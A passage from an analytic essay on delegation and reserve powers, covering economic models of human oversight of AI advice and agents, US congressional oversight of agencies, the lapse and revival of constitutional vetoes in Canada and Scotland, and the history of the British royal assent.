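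Players delegated less often than the model predicted. In two versions of the game, the agent's preferred option paid the principal 35 points and her own paid her 40, and a principal interested only in money should always have delegated. Principals delegated in 35.5% of rounds in one version and 42.7% in the other. Those who delegated earned 30% and 45% more, respectively, than those who kept control. After an agent overruled them, principals were less likely to delegate in the next round. Fehr and colleagues suggest that people keep authority partly to avoid regretting giving it up.

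The player with the final say also searched harder than the model predicts, and the other player searched less. Between 30% and 50% of subordinates made no effort, although a little would have benefited them. Real superiors may therefore lose control more slowly than the model predicts, but their delegates may be more demoralised. Fehr and colleagues still found that the model correctly predicted the direction of the main effects.

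The Zurich principals were spending their own money. In many organisations the person who approves decisions is an employee, and what suits the employee may not suit the firm. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models someone who can accept an AI system's advice or work out the answer alone. It is rational for that person to accept the advice unless their own judgement is more accurate by at least the cost of the effort divided by the sum of the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong. If the effort costs 1 and the reward and penalty are 10 each, the required margin is five percentage points, so a reviewer who would be right 94% of the time will accept advice that is right 90% of the time.

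In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua built a related model, in which people have less reason to stay attentive as the AI improves, and tested it by hiring 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés. The writer Ethan Mollick reports that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none, but Collins (2024), who quotes him in *Human-AI collaboration*, questions this account. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a better delegate never leaves the superior worse off in this way, because she bears all the losses from her own inattention.

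An employer can try to restore reviewers' attention by paying them for accuracy. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that this becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI improves. A reviewer's effort changes the outcome only when the AI has made a mistake, which happens with probability p. Suppose that effort e catches a fraction e of the mistakes and costs the reviewer e²/2. To make e = 0.5 worthwhile, the payment for each correct answer must be 0.5/p, which is 5 when the AI errs one time in ten and 50 when it errs one time in a hundred. More elaborate payments that depend only on accuracy slow this rise but cannot stop it.

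Their remedy is to plant errors and pay a bonus for catching them. If one task in twenty contains a planted error and the bonus is 10, the same reviewer again chooses e = 0.5, however rare the AI's own mistakes are. The expected bonus is only 0.25 per task. But the employer must know the right answers to the planted tasks, and reviewers must not be able to tell which tasks are planted. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of earlier work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on the same paradox, notes that some firms may rationally choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

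### A superior who can no longer find out

In all these models the superior could investigate the facts herself if she wanted to. Aghion and Tirole's superior chooses E afresh for each decision, knowing α. If the excellent delegate in the table became self-serving, with α falling from 0.9 to 0.5, but stayed as well informed as before, she would raise her own chance of learning the facts from 12% to 42% and regain her authority as soon as she needed it.

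She first has to notice that he has changed. She can compare his proposal with her own best choice only when both of them are informed, which happens in about 11% of decisions in the right-hand column. Over twenty decisions she would expect about two such comparisons, and she could conclude little from one disagreement.

The superior also has to be able to investigate as easily as before. Aghion and Tirole mention that superiors get better at monitoring by doing it, and use this to explain why a fast-growing firm loses control of its staff. They don't consider a superior who gets worse at monitoring because she has stopped doing it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects evidence that people's ability to oversee AI agents can weaken as they use them. Some experienced software developers, for instance, come to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

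The principal may also be unable to understand the delegate from the start. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that delegation to bodies such as central banks works because legislatures and voters can monitor them and revoke their powers. A far more capable AI system would understand the principal much better than she understood it. Even a less capable system can narrow what she sees. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI systems that choose which options to show managers and how to frame them. Managers still give final approval, but may never learn of the project they would have preferred.

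In the model, each of these problems makes checking harder. Suppose that by the time the delegate's α falls to 0.5, investigating takes the superior four times as much effort as before. Even if she notices the change at once, her best choice is to investigate only enough to learn the facts about 10% of the time. The delegate then decides in about 85% of cases, roughly as often as when she had good reason to trust him.

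## Telling a power held in reserve from one that has lapsed

A superior who trusts a well-informed delegate may overrule him about once in a hundred decisions, and some principals go far longer without overruling anyone. The Canadian government last annulled a provincial law in 1943. The British government has been able to block bills of the Scottish Parliament since 1999, and first did so in 2023. A veto may go unused because it works and the delegate avoids whatever would provoke it, or because it has lapsed and the delegate does as he pleases without consequence. The number of vetoes is zero in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

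In the 1930s the political scientist Carl Friedrich described a rule of anticipated reactions. People adjust their conduct to avoid a powerful person's objections, so that person often gets compliance without giving an order. A delegate follows this rule when he holds back because he expects the principal to overrule him.

Even a small chance of a veto can deter a delegate. Suppose he gains 1 if a measure survives and loses 9, in wasted work and embarrassment, if the principal strikes it down. He will drop the measure whenever he thinks the chance of a veto is above 10%. There will therefore be no vetoes if he expects the principal to act one time in five, just as there will be none if everyone knows the principal is powerless. Vetoes happen mostly when the delegate misjudges the principal or takes a gamble.

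Counting unanswered provocations is therefore a better way to tell a reserved veto from a lapsed one than counting vetoes. Suppose an observer thinks a veto is equally likely to be reserved or lapsed, and believes that the holder of a reserved veto would respond to an open provocation four times out of five. After one unanswered provocation, the observer should lower the probability that the veto is reserved from 50% to about 17%, and after two, to about 4%. Years in which the delegate wanted nothing objectionable don't change the estimate.

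### Control that leaves little trace

The best-known argument about unused powers concerns the US Congress and the agencies to which it delegates the power to make and enforce rules. Congress rarely held hearings on the agencies and gave their budgets and appointments only perfunctory attention, and its members often knew little about what the agencies did. Many observers concluded that the agencies ran themselves. In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), Weingast and Moran replied that all of this would also be true if Congress had the agencies firmly under control.

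On their account, the subcommittees that set budgets reward agencies for serving members' constituents. Committees influence appointments while the president is still choosing a candidate, so the later confirmation hearing matters little. Staff monitor agencies informally, and Congress saves public hearings and investigations for agencies that get out of hand. Congress needs to use this "club behind the door" less often when the threat of it works better.

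*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares routine inspection to a police patrol and oversight prompted by outside complaints to a fire alarm. Instead of looking for trouble itself, Congress can give interest groups and citizens ways to find out what an agency is doing and to complain, and then step in when they do. Brookings (2016) notes that Congress has tended to prefer alarms, since routine monitoring takes time and wins members few votes. The Office of the Public Guardian also relies heavily on alarms. Alarms work only when someone sees the harm and expects a complaint to be worth the trouble.

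This reasoning can make any inaction look like control. If Congress holds hearings, it is disciplining the agency, and if it holds none, the threat of hearings must be enough. The public may be silent because the agency is behaving well or because people have given up complaining. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe scholars as split along these lines. Some held that expert bureaucrats would systematically mislead legislators, so that delegating amounted to abdicating, while others pointed to the extensive use of oversight. Weingast and Moran accept that rare hearings fit both theories, and they looked for other evidence.

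### What to look for instead

If a delegate is anticipating the principal's wishes, his conduct should change when those wishes do, even without an order. The most useful tests are changes that have nothing to do with the delegate, such as those following a death or an election fought over other issues, because otherwise the same outside event may have influenced both of them. A delegate who does not change his conduct under a principal with opposite views is either very confident in his position or not worried about being overruled.

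Proposals that a delegate withdraws or rewrites after a warning are more direct evidence that a power is held in reserve. They are hard to obtain because the drafts and letters are often confidential. They can also mislead, since a delegate may ask for more than he wants so that he can give some of it up. Warnings that he ignores without consequence are easier to observe, and they are strong evidence that the power has lapsed.

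A third check is whether the people and procedures needed to use the power are still in place. Somebody has to receive the papers, know the deadline and be able to draft the order. In Congress, much of this capacity lies in committees that know what agencies are doing. MacDonald (2023), in *The Rise and Fall of Congressional Oversight of the Bureaucracy*, used transcripts to study the oversight hearings of one House committee, Energy and Commerce, from 1969 to 2018. Oversight fell substantially from the late 1980s, and the committee increasingly examined policies rather than the activities of bureaucrats.

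Weingast and Moran could attribute a fall in hearings to better-behaved agencies. The change in what hearings cover is harder to explain that way. A committee that seldom examines officials' conduct also gets little practice at it. Even weakened oversight may still do some good. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, argues that oversight has a significant effect on agencies even though Congress is badly designed to provide it.

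Finally, one can ask informed people what would follow if the holder used the power. *Conventions in Court* (Vermeule, 2013) distinguishes habits from constitutional conventions, which are unwritten rules that officials follow out of a sense of obligation. If a president stopped pardoning a turkey at Thanksgiving, that would break a habit, and no sensible person would be outraged. An official who breaks a convention can expect retaliation from opponents or punishment from voters.

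Vermeule adds that some officials obey a convention because they fear the consequences and others because they think it right, and that an observer can hardly tell which. Some never consider breaking it. An official who is deterred from using a reserve power only by the political consequences may use it when those consequences become less severe, whereas one who thinks using it would be wrong will probably need persuading first.

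If everyone believes a veto has lapsed, delegates stop taking it into account, and the officials who would carry it out may hesitate if ordered to. Experts' opinions about whether a power has lapsed therefore have some effect on whether it does. Those opinions can also be wrong, as several of the cases below show.

### The Federal Trade Commission and its overseers

Weingast and Moran tested whether the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, acted as its overseers wished. They chose it because by 1979 it was the standard example of an agency out of control. It had tried to restrict television advertising aimed at children, sued the largest oil companies and cereal makers, and investigated undertakers and used-car dealers.

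To measure what the overseers wanted, they used senators' ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group. These ratings alone predicted 82% of senators' votes on matters concerning the commission. They then compared the ratings of the Senate's consumer affairs subcommittee with the share of cases the commission brought under each of its laws between 1964 and 1976.

When the subcommittee's members had higher ratings, the commission brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a recent consumer law. It brought a smaller share under older laws, such as the Robinson-Patman Act, which protects small businesses, and the labelling laws for fur, wool and textiles. The subcommittee chairman's rating had a similar effect on the lending cases. *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (Weingast and Moran 1983) is the fuller version of the study.

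After the 1976 elections the subcommittee shrank from fourteen members to six, only two of whom had served on it before. Between 1977 and 1979 its average rating fell from 57 to 26, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. In 1979 the Senate held hostile hearings. Over the next two years Congress stopped the rule on children's advertising, halted the most controversial investigations and put new curbs on the commission's powers.

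Weingast and Moran conclude that the commission had been doing what its previous overseers wanted. Most of the rules critics attacked in 1979 had begun in Congress or at its urging, and as late as 1977 members of Congress were complaining that the commission moved too slowly. Its chairman from that year, Michael Pertschuk, had been chief of staff of the subcommittee's parent committee in the Senate.

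The statistics are suggestive, but the consumer movement was growing during the same years and could have influenced the senators and the commission separately. The sudden turnover of 1977 offered a cleaner test, but the estimates stop in 1976. Weingast and Moran only use those estimates to predict that the share of lending cases would fall sharply after the turnover.

The commission also failed to anticipate its new overseers in time. Weingast and Moran blame the many proceedings already under way, and perhaps Pertschuk's stubbornness. They may be right, but a theory that explains quiet years by anticipation is weaker if it needs too many special explanations for the year when anticipation failed. I think what followed is better evidence than the regression, because Congress acted once it was provoked.

 

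It is also unclear whether the power belonged to the subcommittee or to the Senate. By 1979 the subcommittee's average rating was 12 points below the Senate's, so an agency that obeyed the subcommittee would have been disobeying most senators. Weingast and Moran thought this a bigger problem than runaway agencies, and doubted that more formal powers would help. By 1982 Congress had put legislative vetoes in 193 statutes. These let it cancel an agency's decision without passing a new law, but Weingast and Moran saw no improvement in the agencies concerned.

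### Whether disuse can end a power

Desuetude is the lapse of a rule or power through long disuse. American courts do not recognise it for ordinary statutes. Chivers (1992) writes in *Desuetude, Due Process, and the Scarlet Letter Revisited* that disuse gives courts no power to nullify or disregard a law. The legal scholar Richard Albert argues that a constitutional power can lapse politically even though its text stays in place.

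Albert (2019), in *Los métodos de la reforma informal*, treats a power as lapsed only if officials have knowingly left it unused for a long time and have publicly repudiated it. A new unwritten rule against using it then binds their successors. This test excludes powers that their designers meant for rare use, such as the Australian governor-general's power to dismiss a government, which Albert calls dormant.

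Albert's main example is the Canadian federal government's power to disallow provincial laws. The provinces are not its delegates in the ordinary sense, but the same question applies to this power. *Original Powers* (Dalwood, 2024) explains that a province's lieutenant governor must send each new law to the governor general, and the federal government then has a year to annul it. It annulled 65 laws between 1867 and 1896, 31 between 1896 and 1920, and 16 between 1920 and 1943, so the rate fell from more than two a year to less than one. The last was an Alberta law against leasing land to enemy aliens or Hutterites, a religious community. Canada's Supreme Court had held in 1938 that the power still existed and was limited only by the procedure for using it.

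Albert thinks the political consequences of disallowance are now intolerable, and the federal government challenges provincial laws in court instead. Most scholars agree that the power is obsolete, but Dalwood argues that politicians never repudiated it in the way Albert's own test requires. In 1971 the federal government offered to abolish disallowance as part of a package that included a charter of rights, but Quebec rejected the package. Ten years later the provinces insisted on a "notwithstanding clause", which lets legislatures override many of the rights in the new charter. The federal government accepted the clause and did not renew its offer to give up disallowance.

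This history is a difficulty for Albert, since politicians who keep a power during a negotiation have hardly disowned it. But it shows only that the federal government thought disallowance worth keeping, perhaps for a later bargain, not that any government expected to use it. In 2023 Saskatchewan used the notwithstanding clause to protect a law requiring parental consent before students under 16 could change their names or pronouns at school. Dalwood, writing in April 2024, wanted the federal government to disallow laws of this kind, but it had disallowed nothing since 1943.

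American lawyers also dispute whether one branch of government can lose power to another by staying silent. In 2011 the Justice Department defended military action in Libya partly by citing earlier operations in which it claimed Congress had acquiesced. Bradley and Morrison (2012) argue in *Historical Gloss and the Separation of Powers* that such claims infer consent from silence too readily. To object formally, Congress has to pass a law, which the president can veto. Individual members gain little from defending Congress, and many feel more loyalty to the president's party than to the institution. Silence is better evidence of consent when it has lasted under both parties, and a president's silence is usually stronger evidence than Congress's, because a president can object alone.

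*Against Constitution by Convention* rejects the idea that politicians can change a constitution by practice. It argues that they hold their powers temporarily and cannot give them away, and that a president who rarely vetoes bills is only showing restraint. The essay also notes that senators often keep quiet about a president's war because they would rather not be on the record.

Much of this disagreement goes away once formal revocability and practical capacity are separated. *Against Constitution by Convention* makes a good case that neglect leaves the legal right intact. Albert describes a holder who has that right but cannot use it in practice. A holder can also keep the practical capacity after losing the formal right. The Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in 1983, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dead Letter, Live Practice* (2025) argues that it never really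 disappeared.

Disuse also makes a power harder to use by leaving people unsure how it works. *Why Write?* (Katz, 2020) quotes the Victorian jurist A. V. Dicey, who likened the power to amend the US Constitution to "a monarch who slumbers and sleeps". The states have never triggered an amending convention, so nobody can be certain how one would run or what it might propose. That uncertainty discourages states from calling one, and it will last until they do.

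### Unused powers that came back

A long-standing restraint can end quickly. For more than a century presidents followed George Washington's example and served no more than two terms, and some people came to think that a third was forbidden. Franklin Roosevelt won a third in 1940. Thomas Jefferson began the convention of sending the president's annual message to Congress in writing. Woodrow Wilson broke it by delivering the message in person, and Vermeule reports that presidents are now expected to do the same.

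The notwithstanding clause once seemed close to lapsing. Albert's *The Reincarnation of the Notwithstanding Clause* placed it in a "constitutional purgatory" between illegitimacy and desuetude. Albert (2018) discussed how to revive it in *The Desuetude of the Notwithstanding Clause*. Quebec used it in 2019 for a law on religious symbols, and Saskatchewan's law followed in 2023.

Section 35 of the Scotland Act 1998 lets a British government minister stop a Scottish bill from going for royal assent, even if its subject is within the Scottish Parliament's powers. The minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that the bill would breach international obligations, harm defence or national security, or change the law on matters reserved to London in a way that damages how that law works. The minister normally has four weeks after the bill passes to intervene.

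In December 2022 the Scottish Parliament voted by 86 to 39 to make it easier for people to change their legal sex. The Scottish Secretary, Alister Jack, blocked the bill in January 2023 with the first section 35 order, arguing that it would interfere with equality law across Great Britain. The Scottish government challenged the order in court, lost in December 2023 and decided not to appeal. More than 23 years of disuse had not weakened the power's legal effect.

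The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress overturn a new agency rule by a simple majority in each house, with limited debate in the Senate. The president must sign the resolution, or Congress must override a veto. Congress used the act successfully once in its first two decades, in 2001, against a rule on workplace injuries. It then overturned 16 rules in 2017 and 2018, three in 2021 and at least 16 in the first half of 2025.

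Anticipation explains little of the long gap in the use of the Congressional Review Act. Presidents seldom agree to cancel their own agencies' rules, so the act is useful mainly when a new president and a friendly Congress inherit rules from the other party. Those conditions are rare, but they existed in 2009, when Congress did not use the act, and again in 2017, when it did. A power can therefore look lapsed because its holder has seldom had a chance to use it.

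Agencies have since begun to take the Congressional Review Act into account. In the spring of 2024, the Biden administration hurried to finish important rules before the date after which the next Congress could easily overturn them. This is a limited form of anticipated reaction, because the threat affected the timing of the agencies' decisions more than their content.

Having a working procedure helped both powers return, but it cannot fully explain why they did, because Canada's disallowance power has one too. A clearer difference is that no other mechanism had replaced them. Canadian courts can strike down many of the provincial laws that a federal government might once have disallowed. A British minister who objects to a Scottish bill cannot rely on a court to stop it if the bill is within the Scottish Parliament's powers. Without the Congressional Review Act, a new administration usually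 has to repeal a rule through a separate, slow procedure or win enough Senate votes to overcome a filibuster.

The British minister also had an easier case to make in public. Section 35 sets out grounds that a court can examine, so Jack could present the order as protecting laws that are London's responsibility. Canada's federal government can disallow a provincial law simply because it thinks the law is unwise. The constitutional scholar Peter Hogg, whom Dalwood quotes, thought the province could then give the unanswerable reply that its own voters should judge.

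## Vetoes that custom forbids: the British royal assent

A British bill becomes law only when the monarch agrees to it, a step known as royal assent. According to the *Royal Assent* entry in UK Parliament's glossary, the monarch still has the right to refuse, but this no longer happens and assent is a formality. A monarch who did refuse would get much the same reply that Hogg expected from a Canadian province, that the voters can judge their own representatives. Parliament is not the monarch's delegate in the way that an attorney is a donor's, but the veto is still a right to overrule. It has stayed in the law for three centuries, while monarchs have lost the ability to use it.

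### When monarchs refused bills

In 1680 both houses of Parliament passed a bill to repeal an Elizabethan law against Puritans. Charles II disliked the bill but did not want to be seen refusing it, so he had a clerk leave it off the list of bills awaiting his assent. Crampin (2019), in *Precedent for Delaying Royal Assent*, explains that refusals were not uncommon at the time, yet the Commons called this manoeuvre a "Great Violation of the Constitution of Parliaments". The king could veto a bill openly but had no right to keep it from being presented for assent. His attempt to avoid an open veto suggests that using one was already politically damaging.

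William III used the veto more freely, and in January 1694 he refused a bill meant to stop the Crown from buying MPs' loyalty with paid offices. *Debates in 1694*, part of the collection of parliamentary speeches known as Grey's Debates, records that the Commons debated the refusal the next day. Several members said the king had every right to a veto. Sir Thomas Clarges complained that Parliament used to settle its grievances before voting the king money, and now voted the money first. Robert Harley reminded the House that it could refuse the king money: "The King, indeed, hath a Negative Voice; so have you in Money."

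The House of Commons resolved, with only two or three members dissenting, that whoever had advised the refusal was an enemy of the Crown and the kingdom. But it then declined to ask the king who his advisers were, and its journal shows that members voted down a paragraph hinting that a distrustful Parliament would be less able to support his government. William answered politely but promised nothing, and the bill did not become law. Later that year he accepted the Triennial Act, which required regular elections, although he had refused an earlier version.

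The veto therefore still worked in 1694. But the king depended on the Commons to pay for his war with France, and members had found a way to punish a refusal by blaming his advisers instead of him. Advisers who might be blamed had a strong reason to recommend assent.

### Queen Anne and the Scottish militia

After England and Scotland united in 1707, the Commons resolved to organise Scotland's militia, a part-time local force, in the same way as England's. Both houses passed a bill to do so, but news of an invasion came before the bill could receive royal assent.

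*First Parliament of Great Britain*, in The History and Proceedings of the House of Commons (1742), describes the week in which Queen Anne refused the Scottish militia bill. On 4 March 1708 a minister told the Commons that the French were preparing a fleet at Dunkirk. On 11 March Anne came to the House of Lords, approved eight public bills and three private ones, and then told both houses that the fleet had sailed with the Pretender on board. The Pretender was James Stuart, her Catholic half-brother, who claimed her throne and had many supporters in Scotland. She refused the militia bill that same day on the advice of her ministers, who feared that a Scottish militia might fight for him.

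The House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders* (2007) records this as the last time a monarch exercised the power. Many writers date it to 1707 because the English year then began on 25 March.

The refusal is weak evidence that Anne could defy Parliament, because she followed her ministers' advice and Parliament probably agreed with them by then. The Globalist's *UK* (2019), an opinion article, goes further and argues that the veto expressed Parliament's will, since everyone wanted to reverse the earlier decision. No vote proves this, but the Commons' conduct fits it. In 1694 the House had condemned the king's advisers within a day, whereas in 1708 it thanked the Queen for her news of the invasion and promised to pay whatever the country's defence cost. The 1742 collection does not mention the rejected bill. The ministers had used the veto as a quick way to withdraw a measure overtaken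 by events. The 1708 refusal doesn't show whether Anne could have blocked a bill that her ministers and both houses still wanted.

### How disuse became a duty

Later monarchs may at first have had little to veto. Ministers came to depend on the support of the Commons, and a bill that ministers opposed was unlikely to get through both houses. A king who disliked a proposal could also try to stop it earlier, by persuading ministers not to introduce it. Decades could therefore have passed without a refusal even if no one thought refusing was wrong.

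By the nineteenth century people thought the Crown could no longer veto bills. The journalist Walter Bagehot wrote in 1867 that the Crown "has lost its veto" and that the Queen would have to sign her own death warrant if both houses sent it to her. *No Discretion*, an essay by the Canadian scholar James Bowden on Parliamentum, quotes him alongside a Canadian government order of 1882 that called the veto obsolete. The order added that ministers who could not accept a bill must resign and leave others to submit it for assent.

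Bowden applies a test proposed by the constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings, who held that a convention needs precedents, officials who believe a rule binds them, and a good reason for the rule. The line of precedents is long, but it consists entirely of monarchs signing bills, which habit alone would also produce. Belief is harder to establish, and Bowden quotes Hogg, who knew of no monarch or governor who had ever explicitly acknowledged the duty to assent. Bowden replies that the monarchy's own website described the sovereign as "required to assent". He concedes that nobody can date the veto's disappearance exactly.

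In 1914, almost half a century after Bagehot had pronounced the royal veto dead, George V still treated it as a last resort. He took legal advice about refusing the bill to give Ireland its own parliament. He thought he would need convincing evidence that a refusal would avert a national disaster, and he gave his assent.

In 1972 the government had to put the convention in writing. A member of the public, McWhirter, asked the Queen to refuse the European Communities Bill, which took Britain into what became the European Union, because he thought it would restrict Parliament's powers. In an article for the University of Sydney, the constitutional lawyer Anne Twomey recounts that the government's first draft reply described the convention as applying to bills that both houses had passed and that ministers advised the Queen to approve. The Lord Chancellor's Office found that ministers give no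 such advice, so officials removed those words. The final letter called the convention "a custom of the realm" and did not mention ministers, according to another paper by Twomey, quoted in a reader's comment on an article by the Oxford lawyer Nick Barber.

The change was substantive, because the first wording would have let ministers defeat a bill by not advising assent, while the final wording gives them no say once both houses have passed it. The same reader quotes the Clerk of the House of Commons, who wrote in 1954 that submitting the list of bills to the Queen implied ministerial advice to approve them. Senior officials had thus given opposite accounts of one of the constitution's most routine procedures within twenty years, and nobody had needed to know which was right because nobody had refused a bill.

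### What a refusal would cost

A royal veto would take effect immediately, without a majority or soldiers to enforce it, because a bill without assent is not law. The veto fails only one of the conditions for practical capacity set out earlier in this report, which is that others accept its use. Their refusal would soon undermine the rest of the monarch's position.

If the monarch refused assent to a bill, the ministers might resign. The monarch would then have to find others with the support of the Commons, which had just passed the bill. Without such ministers, nobody could raise taxes or run the government for long. An election would become a vote on the monarchy as well as the bill. Parliament might try to abolish the veto, but the monarch could legally veto that too. The dispute would then be settled by politics or force, as in 1689, when Parliament offered James II's crown to William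 and Mary.

A monarch therefore has to compare the harm a bill would do with the risk of losing the throne by refusing it. Suppose the monarch puts the harm at 10 and the value of keeping the throne at 1,000. If refusing carries even a 2% risk of losing the throne, the expected loss is 20, so signing is the better choice. The monarch is in a similar position to Aghion and Tirole's superior who can stop a delegate but loses something by doing so, except that the monarch could lose far more than most single decisions would justify.

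Refusing assent makes sense in this calculation only if the bill is exceptionally harmful or the risk is very small. Both might be true of a bill that most voters regarded as an attack on democracy. An honest monarch who believes that refusing would be wrong may never make this calculation.

### What remains of the power

Robert Blackburn, a professor of constitutional law at King's College London, argues that royal assent now only certifies that a bill has been through the proper parliamentary procedures. In his view, the monarch should not judge the bill's content, however bad it is.

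Rodney Brazier, another constitutional scholar, leaves a small exception. In a passage quoted on the legal blog Head of Legal, he imagines a government extending the life of Parliament "for no proper reason". The Queen would be acting as the constitution's ultimate guardian if she vetoed that bill, though Brazier thinks that in most circumstances she would do better to dissolve Parliament and let the electorate decide. Carl Gardner, who writes the blog, sees an advantage in leaving the matter to convention, because politicians can be sure of getting their laws as long as they behave normally but become less sure once they start to test the limits of democracy.

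Gardner was criticising groups that had petitioned the Queen to refuse assent to a health bill in 2012. By his argument, such petitions do harm because the exception can deter a government only if people reserve it for attacks on democracy itself. Invoking it against an ordinary bill makes it look more like a partisan tactic.

Blackburn's rule is easier to follow, and under it the monarch doesn't have to decide which bills are undemocratic. Brazier's exception handles the extreme case better, but it deters a government intent on cancelling elections only if that government expects the monarch to refuse assent and officials to respect the refusal, and nobody can test that in advance.

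### Whether ministers could use it

In 2019 the argument turned to whether ministers might control the veto. Theresa May's government had no majority, and MPs from several parties were trying to pass a law, which the government opposed, to prevent Britain from leaving the European Union without an agreement. Sir Stephen Laws, formerly the government's chief drafter of legislation, wrote that if the Speaker let MPs bypass a rule giving the government control over spending proposals, ministers might think themselves entitled to advise the Queen to refuse assent. He wrote that it was "not straightforward" how she should respond.

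Mark Elliott, a professor of public law at Cambridge, replied in *Can the Government veto legislation*, a post on his blog Public Law for Everyone, that the question was perfectly straightforward. One convention requires the monarch to follow ministers' advice when using most legal powers. A separate convention requires assent to any bill that both houses have properly passed. Elliott argued that the first convention exists to settle what the monarch should do where there is a choice, and that assent involves no choice, so the Queen would have a duty to ignore ministers who advised refusal. Laws objected that Elliott had misrepresented him, saying he had meant to warn of a risk that should not be allowed to happen. Elliott answered that the paper treated a lawful refusal as at least possible.

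Barber (2013), in *Can Royal Assent Be Refused on the Advice of the Prime Minister?*, had reached Elliott's conclusion from the convention's purpose, which is to give elected representatives the final word on legislation. A prime minister's veto would defeat that purpose just as a monarch's would.

Brazier, however, had left open the possibility that ministers could advise the monarch to refuse assent, and Barber found the same view in books by Geoffrey Marshall and Adam Tomkins. Tomkins replied that the most important convention is that the monarch acts on advice, and that the prime minister would have to answer to the Commons afterwards. Anthony Bradley, author of a standard textbook, agreed that such advice might sometimes be proper, and wondered whether the 1708 refusal illustrated the kind of emergency that could justify it.

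The analogy with 1708 is poor. Anne's ministers depended mainly on her favour, and Parliament does not seem to have minded her veto. In 2019, ministers would have been using Elizabeth II to defeat the House of Commons, whose confidence they needed. Twomey, in the University of Sydney article, adds that a government that thinks a bill important enough to veto has probably lost the confidence of the Commons once the bill passes. The monarch need not follow the advice of ministers who have lost that confidence, so treating the bill as important enough to veto would undermine the advice to veto it.

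Another proposal was that ministers could delay a bill instead of having the Queen refuse it. The legal philosopher John Finnis suggested that the Lord Chancellor, a minister, could lawfully withhold a bill from her. Crampin answers that obtaining assent is the job of the Clerk of the Crown in Chancery, who acts as an officer of Parliament and must do it at the earliest opportunity. He also points to the reaction of 1680. Convention forbids the monarch to use her legal power to refuse assent, but nobody has a legal power to keep a bill from reaching her.

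Elliott and Barber have the better argument on principle, and the government's own 1972 research supports them on practice. But a convention depends partly on what informed people believe, and several leading authorities believed otherwise. The bill received assent without delay in April 2019. Later that year the Supreme Court ruled in *Miller (No 2)* that the prime minister's advice to suspend Parliament was unlawful. Twomey notes that one might now argue that advice to refuse assent would also be unlawful and therefore have no effect.

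### Four heads of state who tried

No British monarch has refused a bill since 1708, so the evidence on what a refusal might lead to has to come from elsewhere.

King Baudouin of Belgium, a devout Catholic, told his government in March 1990 that he could not in conscience sign a law permitting some abortions, and asked it to find a way for the law to pass without him. In early April the ministers declared him unable to reign, under a clause meant for a king who was ill or in enemy hands, and signed the law themselves. Parliament restored him within days. The constitution still requires royal approval of laws, but the ministers had shown they could work around a king who withheld it. In 2014 his nephew, King Philippe, signed a law allowing euthanasia for children despite a petition against it.

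Grand Duke Henri of Luxembourg lost the power altogether. In December 2008 he said he would not approve a bill legalising euthanasia. Parliament responded, with his agreement, by amending the constitution so that the Grand Duke would no longer approve laws but only promulgate (formally announce) them. The amendment took effect in March 2009, and the euthanasia law followed a few days later.

In Liechtenstein the threat of a veto strengthened the prince. Hereditary Prince Alois, who governs on his father's behalf, announced in 2011 that he would veto a proposal to legalise abortion even if voters approved it. They narrowly rejected it, and no one can know how many thought voting for it was pointless. Campaigners then proposed to end his power to veto referendum results. The prince indicated that his family would withdraw from politics if they succeeded. In July 2012 about 76% of voters rejected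 the change.

In the Australian case, the Queen's representative dismissed a government rather than refusing assent. In October 1975 the opposition-controlled Senate blocked the budget of Gough Whitlam's Labor government. Whitlam had a majority in the lower house and refused to call a general election. On 11 November the governor-general, Sir John Kerr, dismissed him and appointed the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser. The Senate passed the budget, Kerr dissolved both houses, and Fraser won the December election by a landslide.

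Kerr gave Whitlam no warning, partly because Whitlam could have asked the Queen to remove him first. An official may have to use a reserve power by surprise if the person it is meant to restrain can have the official dismissed. Whitlam's supporters never forgave Kerr, who left office early, in 1977, after repeated protests. The power survived, but no governor-general has dismissed a federal government since.

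Much of the difference lies in what voters and politicians could do about the refusal. Baudouin and Henri opposed a parliamentary majority on private grounds, and neither was prepared to fight. Belgian ministers could stretch a constitutional clause, and Luxembourg's parliament could change the constitution quickly. Alois, unlike them, had voters' support for his veto and could credibly threaten to leave. Liechtenstein's constitution had also allowed citizens to vote to abolish the monarchy since 2003, which made it easier for him to present his powers as something they had chosen to keep. Kerr had the support of one house and put the dispute to voters within weeks. Fraser's victory made Kerr's decision much harder to reverse, though it doesn't prove that Kerr was right to act, since voters were also judging Whitlam's economic record.

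A British monarch who vetoed an ordinary bill would be in a position like Henri's. A monarch faced with a bill to cancel elections would have a better chance by letting the voters decide as soon as possible, as Kerr did. This is close to Brazier's preference for dissolving Parliament. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 removed that option, and a 2022 law restored it.

### Who gained from the decay

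This account has so far treated the loss of practical capacity as a failure, but most people in Britain would regard the end of the royal veto as an improvement. It moved power from a hereditary monarch to politicians whom voters elect and can remove. On Barber's account, the convention makes the law of assent compatible with democracy, and a monarch who regained the ability to refuse bills would be taking power from the public.

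Some of the power went to ministers, however, and they do not always need Parliament's agreement to use it. Under a separate rule, Parliament cannot complete its debates on bills that affect the Crown's own powers or interests without royal consent, which the monarch gives or withholds on ministers' advice. The New York Review of Books reports that in 1999 the Queen vetoed a bill, opposed by the government, that would have moved the power to authorise military strikes on Iraq from her to the Commons. Barber's objection to a prime minister's veto also applies to withholding consent, although this stops a bill before either house has finally approved it and attracts far less attention.

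Losing the veto also removed a possible safeguard against a Commons that tried to keep itself in office. The Parliament Act 1911 allows the Commons to override the House of Lords on most bills, but not on a bill to extend the life of a Parliament beyond five years. The Lords can therefore still block the kind of bill that worries Brazier, if its unelected members are willing.

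## Legislatures that may refuse but do not

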